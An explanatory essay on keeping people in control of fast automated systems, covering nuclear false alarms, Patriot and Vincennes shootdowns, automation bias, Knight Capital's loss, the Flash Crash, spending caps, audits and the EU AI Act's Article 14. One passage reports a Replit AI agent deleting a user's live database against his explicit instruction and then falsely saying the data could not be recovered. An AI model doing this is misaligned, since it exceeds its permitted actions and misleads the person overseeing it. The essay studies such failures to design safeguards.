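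Russian satellites were watching the missile fields in the United States and almost certainly showed no launches there. They couldn't see submarines in the Atlantic or Pacific, which may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the Norwegian rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards, and rates the danger at three out of ten. Norway had announced the launch in advance, which would have given the radar operators a better check than ten minutes of tracking, but the message never reached them.

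### When people were present and still fired

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code that Iranian fighters used.

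The inquiry suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The captain had time for a check, and rereading the altitude on a screen would have taken seconds. But the crew, who might have corrected a false alarm, created one because they already expected an attack.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with computer errors. In one, a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning from Iraq as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms, and that missing communications equipment had cut the battery off from the wider picture of the airspace. The ministry also judged that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado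 as its path changed. Waiting would have been risky, though, because a real missile might have hit them.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft.

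Experiments show the same deference to machines. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of important events, while those with one noticed 59% of the events that the aid missed. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% followed the recommendation, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. In a related study, every professional pilot who received a false engine-fire message in a simulator shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

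Time pressure tends to increase this deference. Stephen Rice and David Keller found in 2009 that people searching images for a target followed an automated aid more when they had less time, and did better as a result. Following a good aid is sensible when there is no time to look, but a hurried reviewer is also least likely to notice the rare case in which the aid is wrong. The students' mistakes show that having time isn't enough, since they could have looked at the other instruments and often didn't.

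### What the record of near-misses leaves out

Anyone who studies nuclear false alarms does so in a world where none of them led to nuclear war, so the record is a poor guide to the danger. If each of the seven nuclear alarms described above had carried a 1% chance of war, the chance of getting through all seven would have been 93%. At 10% each, it would still have been 48%. We therefore can't tell from seven escapes whether people were reliable or lucky.

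The record is also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no log of computer faults that sent false data, although its staff told Hart and Goldwater that there might be two or three a year. Petrov's alarm stayed secret until the 1990s. With conventional weapons, the record is instead biased towards failures. The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns are famous because people died, while a crew that waits a minute and recognises an airliner rarely prompts an inquiry.

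None of the American alarms came at the height of a crisis. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if tensions had been worse or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm. Leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe an alarm. If they believe that an attack is likely on one day in 100, and false alarms still come on one day in 1,000, they will think an unchecked alarm is 91% likely to be real. One independent sensor that shows nothing would reduce that to about 9%, and a second to 0.1%. Time to check other sensors is therefore most valuable in a crisis, when leaders feel the most pressure to act quickly.

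### Waiting when the attack is real

Waiting can be very dangerous if the alarm is true. Bombers have only a few minutes to escape, and missiles from submarines could destroy many sensors and command posts soon after the first warning. Officers who have seen many false alarms may also dismiss a real one, as Brown feared in 1980.

Launching missiles in response to a warning makes sense only if:

p·B > (1 − p)·H

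Let p be the chance that the attack is real, B the benefit of a prompt launch if it is, and H the harm if it isn't. To justify a prompt launch, B would have to be 99 times as large as H if p is 1%, but only about a hundredth as large if p is 99%. It is hard to see how B could be even as large as H, because retaliation can't stop missiles already in flight, although it might destroy some that the enemy has not yet fired, and a mistaken launch could start a war that kills millions.

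Supporters of prompt launch reply that its main value is deterrence, because an enemy that expects immediate retaliation is less likely to attack. That argument is strongest for a country whose weapons an enemy could destroy on the ground, and weaker for one with submarines at sea, which can retaliate hours or days later.

Governments can give themselves more time to decide by making their forces harder to destroy, with hardened silos, mobile launchers or submarines. They can also send up bombers while they decide, since bombers can be recalled and missiles can't. Better sensors help too. Satellites extended American warning of long-range missiles from about 15 minutes to between 25 and 30. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a satellite in a different orbit, so that sunlight couldn't cause a false reading in both views at once. A stock exchange can give people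 time by pausing trading automatically, but nobody can pause a missile, so nuclear powers have to arrange the extra time in advance.

Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s, gave leaders more time in another way. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their own deaths had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was troubled that Perimeter left those orders to a few people and relied heavily on automation. He also thought that US planning for launch under attack, from the late 1970s, had weakened the safeguard of confirming an attack before launching.

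### Pledges to keep people in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such a decision.

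About 60 countries endorsed wording close to the American pledge at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. That November, presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed a narrower statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Neither China nor the United States signed a broader declaration on military AI at the next military AI summit, in Spain in February 2026.

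These commitments have no verification system, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces through a shared command network includes nuclear command and control, and uses AI to analyse incoming information faster.

A president could keep sole control of the launch order and still act on a false picture assembled by software that only "informs" the decision. Podvig warns that a call to NORAD might not resolve an alarm if nobody there knew how an AI system had produced its assessment. In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the computer's picture with the sensors' own data. None of the pledges requires governments to preserve such an independent check or sets a minimum time for using it.

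## Limits set beforehand and audits made afterwards

A trading firm can't give its staff more time to decide, as a government with well-protected missiles can. But the firm can still choose in advance what its software may do, stop the software if it goes wrong, and examine the results later.

The couple who lost a flat because neither looked at a phone could likewise have told their agent to apply at once for any flat under 1,500 pounds a month in two named districts, but to make no more than three applications a day and to pay nothing. They would have chosen the type of flat in advance, and could still have withdrawn an application they regretted.

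### How much a fast system can lose

People can limit the size of each action, the rate of actions, the places where a system may act, how long it may run before someone renews its authority, and what it has permission to do at all. If a system goes wrong, the most it can lose before someone stops it is:

greatest loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to detect and stop

If people have also set a lower total cap that stops the system automatically, that cap is the greatest possible loss. Suppose an agent that buys office supplies can place ten orders a minute, each for up to 50 pounds, and a fault makes every order worthless. Someone notices and stops it after 30 minutes. The table changes one of these conditions at a time.

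| Change | Greatest loss |
|---|---|
| None | 15,000 pounds |
| No order above 20 pounds | 6,000 pounds |
| The agent's authority runs out after ten minutes | 5,000 pounds |
| No more than two orders a minute | 3,000 pounds |
| An alarm gets someone to stop it within five minutes | 2,500 pounds |
| Spending stops at 2,000 pounds in total | 2,000 pounds |

If a company limits only the size or rate of an agent's orders, the loss from bad orders keeps growing until somebody notices. A cap on total spending limits the loss even if nobody notices. An expiry time does too, unless someone renews the agent's authority without checking its orders. Limiting the agent to suppliers that accept returns wouldn't reduce the number of bad orders, but the company would get most of its money back.

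The formula fails if the estimated loss per action is wrong. A £20 order for the wrong chemical could do far more than £20 of damage.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, lost a large sum through a fast trading system that had no working cap. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

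In the last days of July, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new software switched on the old code. The old code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the code again.

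When the market opened, the server began filling 212 customer orders over and over. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

If Knight's loss had grown evenly, a $20 million cap would have stopped the system after about two minutes and saved about $440 million. The saving could have been a little smaller, because Knight would still have held about $300 million of unwanted positions and might have lost more closing them.

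A cap on positions would have been easier to apply, because software can count shares more reliably than it can estimate losses. Knight already had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, and the faulty server must have passed it within about a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so at the same rate, stopping at the limit would have cost it around $140,000. But the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop orders. Staff had to monitor positions on a screen that didn't display the limits, gave no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

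Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too. With losses of $10 million a minute, even a 10% chance that the system was out of control would have given each minute of diagnosis an expected cost of $1 million. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect the system before investigating.

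Knight also had plenty of time for a human check before the market opened. A second technician could have compared the servers on any of several days. Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the old code. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts.

### Rules for checking orders

Before 2010, some American brokers let fast customers send orders through the broker's exchange connection with no checks, because checks took time. The consultancy Aite Group estimated that this "naked access" made up 38% of American share trading in 2009. A broker that insisted on checks risked losing its fastest customers to one that didn't.

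The SEC ended the practice in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule already applied to Knight when its server failed. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls, mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. The SEC found that they hadn't considered what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012, its chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing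 that it didn't certify that the controls themselves complied.

The EU has had more detailed rules since January 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages, and must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of repeated executions, a strategy must shut down automatically until a designated staff member restarts it. A working control like this would probably have stopped Knight's server very quickly.

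Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, but they didn't prevent a large mistake at Citigroup in May 2022. A trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest triggered a pop-up with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode it without reading them. Citigroup's software sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million.

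### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Even a limit that works can do harm if it restricts the wrong thing. In the Flash Crash, American share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then quickly recovered most of that. According to the official report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, one investor's automated sale of 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts played a large part in the fall. The selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Fast traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

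CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, said the investor accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its customer and its market, but these figures make it unlikely that the investor's program caused the whole fall.

Other automatic limits made the last second worse. To limit their losses, many investors had placed stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, CME's chairman told the Senate how these orders triggered one another (Duffy, 2010). A stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price from 1,062 points to 1,060.25. That triggered more stop orders, which took it to 1,059, where another order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056.

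More stop orders were about to follow when the exchange's software paused trading, as it did whenever stop orders would move the price by more than six points, or about half a percent. For five seconds, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

Few people could have worked out what was happening in five seconds, so most of the new orders probably came from programs or from traders already about to buy. Somebody had made the important human decision long before, when they chose six points and five seconds.

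A recovery after one pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it, since prices that have fallen too far tend to recover anyway. A fund tracking the same index began to recover at almost the same moment without a pause. But traders keep the two prices close together, so the pause in futures may have helped both. Duffy points out that some individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in them, but orders went to other exchanges that hadn't. Accenture's shares fell to one cent 104 seconds after New York slowed trading in them, and Procter & Gamble's reached their low after 83 seconds. His third example, 3M, doesn't support the argument, because by the times he gives, it reached its low nearly five minutes before New York acted.

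Separate circuit breakers, meant to halt the whole market, did not operate that day. The Dow Jones index fell by slightly less than 10%, and at that hour only a 20% fall would have triggered them. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which triggers a 15-minute halt, long enough for people to talk to each other. The new breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, and an industry study by the MWCB Working Group concluded that they had worked as intended. That is good evidence that they stopped trading when they should, but weaker evidence that prices would have fallen further without them.

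A pause can also interrupt a justified price change. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee praised the five-second pause but thought it might be too short after major news. On 9 April 2025, an announcement about pausing tariffs triggered several pauses in index futures, according to Interactive Brokers. The exchange couldn't tell from the speed of the price change whether traders were reacting to news or to each other. But an unnecessary delay of a few seconds does investors little harm, and everyone in that market has to wait. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* explains that a sudden move in a leading contract can now pause a whole group of related futures and their options, which leaves traders fewer other markets to send their orders to.

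### Undoing what a system has done

People can correct a fast decision afterwards if it can be reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, suggest designing systems whose actions can be undone, which would let people keep meaningful control even where much is automated. A company can restore a deleted file in seconds, but undoing a trade takes something away from the other party.

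After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments earlier, a threshold they chose after the event. Suppose a trader bought a $100 share for $30 during the crash and sold it for $60. The exchange would cancel the purchase, which was 70% below the earlier price, but let the sale stand, because it was only 40% below. The trader would then have to buy another share for about $100 to deliver, and would lose about $40. Traders who fear this may stay away in the next crash, when the market most needs buyers.

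CME Group therefore asked for uniform standards that define in advance which trades an exchange will cancel. Its own exchanges already published price ranges in which trades always stand, and they cancelled none that day. By 2012, stock exchanges had clearer rules too. They cancelled trades in only six of the stocks that Knight's server had bought and sold by mistake, and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest.

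### Whether audits change behaviour

An audit can't give Knight its money back, but the prospect of one may make other firms more careful. Suppose a firm saves 100,000 pounds by skipping a safety check, and auditors catch one such firm in 20. The penalty then has to exceed 2 million pounds before skipping the check loses money on average. It deters a firm less if the firm would go bankrupt before paying that much.

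Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The settlement came 14 months after the accident and was less than 3% of the $460 million the firm had already lost. Other trading firms probably learned more from that loss than from the penalty. Penalties matter more when the harm falls on outsiders, because the firm then has no such loss to learn from.

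Good experimental evidence shows that audits change what people do. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Some money still went missing, and officials gave more of the project jobs to relatives, which auditors were less likely to punish.

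California's workplace safety inspections, some of which the state assigned at random, had a similar effect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in *Science* in 2012 that inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards and 26% lower injury costs. They detected no loss of jobs or sales. At least in that case, occasional inspections made firms safer without an obvious competitive penalty.

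The people in both studies knew that an inspector might come. An audit of an AI system has to work by influencing the company that runs it, since a fine has no effect on the software. The company also needs a record of what information the system had and what it did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) recommends linked records that trace the original data through each decision to its effects. Without these records, an auditor may find that a customer lost money but be unable to tell which of several agents made the mistake.

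### Limits on AI agents

Companies began to build such limits into AI agents in 2025. That October, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, which restricts the files the agent can change and the internet addresses it can reach. The agent can work within those limits without asking, so people can approve a folder once instead of approving hundreds of commands. Anthropic reported that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in its own use.

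Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer sign a mandate in advance that sets the price limit, timing and other conditions for a purchase. Google's example is an agent that buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale. No person could approve that purchase in time, but the customer can take as long as they like to decide the mandate's terms.

An instruction in plain language is a much weaker limit, because an agent can ignore or misread it. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, which is a stronger limit because an agent can't delete a database it has no access to.

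Darapaneni and colleagues coined the term "action control" for this shift, in which companies that have long restricted which data a program can read now also have to restrict what it can do. Among the functions that any system for governing agents needs, they list what they call a "budget and breaker", meaning a spending limit and an automatic stop. Companies publish little about whether they set such limits or how often the limits stop anything.

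### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy.

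Article 14 mostly calls for supervised operation, so a lender could let software decide on loans while staff watch and correct it. It requires prior approval only when a system identifies someone by face or another bodily feature. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

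A company that set limits in advance and reviewed the results once a year would probably not comply, because nobody would be overseeing the system while it ran. The article is less clear about systems that are too fast for anyone to override individual decisions. Being able to reverse an output later may be enough if the person affected can be restored to their original position.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses that, according to the National Law Review, include hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. The European Union cites late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. Systems already on the market when the duty starts are exempt unless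 their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release a hiring system in November 2027 and avoid the duty for as long as it did not change the design significantly.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and falls mainly on developers, although bias also depends on where and how people use the system. Blocking the whole order would probably have achieved more than telling the Citigroup trader about automation bias.

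### Where limits and audits fail

A cap on the number of actions doesn't prevent irreversible harm from a single action, such as an agent e-mailing a hospital's patient records to a stranger. The safest remedy is to deny the agent access to the records, or to require prior approval for that kind of action alone. This need not slow other work much, since less than 1% of the agent actions that Anthropic examined appeared irreversible.

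Slow detection is more dangerous when each harm is small. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to demand money from people who had received benefits. The software spread their yearly income evenly over the year, so it often wrongly calculated that they had earned too much while claiming. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. That averages about 4,000 dollars per person, so no sensible limit on the size of a single claim would have stopped the scheme.

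A check of a few hundred random cases could have exposed Robodebt's error within weeks. But government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that the method had no legal basis, and officials used it anyway. An audit protects people only if the auditor has the power to stop the system. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related difficulty with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation software causes. A regulator would therefore find it much harder to punish a platform for those harms than to punish a carmaker for a faulty brake.

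People who write limits can't foresee every situation. Knight had a rule against orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 that caused the loss. An agent may also get round a limit by accident. If it may spend at most £100 per order, it can buy a £900 machine in ten parts. A cap on total spending is harder to evade because it applies however the agent divides the spending.

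Competitors can also push a firm to loosen its limits. Suppose looser limits earn a trading firm an extra 5 million pounds a year but bring a 5% annual chance of losing 200 million. Loosening them loses the firm 5 million a year on average. Yet it has about a 60% chance of going ten years without an accident, and until one happens it will look better run than rivals that kept tighter limits. Those rivals' managers may well copy it if their bonuses depend on this year's profit. This pressure is weaker than the pressure to drop prior approval, because prior approval delays every action, while a generous cap has no effect on most days. A regulator can remove much of the pressure to loosen limits by setting the same minimum standard for every firm, as the SEC did with naked access.

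### Whether people are still in control

Narayanan and Kapoor count audits, monitoring and automatic stops as control, so they would say that people who rely on these methods are still in control. Most large organisations already work this way. A bank's head office sets lending limits, watches the losses and sends auditors rather than approving each loan, and it is still considered to be in charge of its branches. Likewise, the navy can hold a ship's captain responsible for the decision to switch a missile defence to automatic.

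The comparison with a bank branch also suggests why others would disagree. A branch manager who meets a strange case can recognise that the limits weren't set with it in mind and phone head office, whereas software may carry on as if the case were ordinary. Knight's managers had full authority over their system for all 45 minutes but couldn't use that authority well, because they didn't understand what the system was doing. If competition keeps loosening the limits, as one would expect from the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, people may end up with the right to set limits but no practical freedom to tighten them.

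For trades, payments and code, the first answer seems right as long as the possible loss is capped, somebody will notice a fault, and the firm can afford to fix it. It is much less convincing when a court sends someone to prison or a social worker takes a child into care. The person affected has a claim to have their own case considered by a person, even if the overall error rate is low. But most decisions of that kind can wait hours or days for someone to review them, so speed is rarely a reason to give up prior approval.
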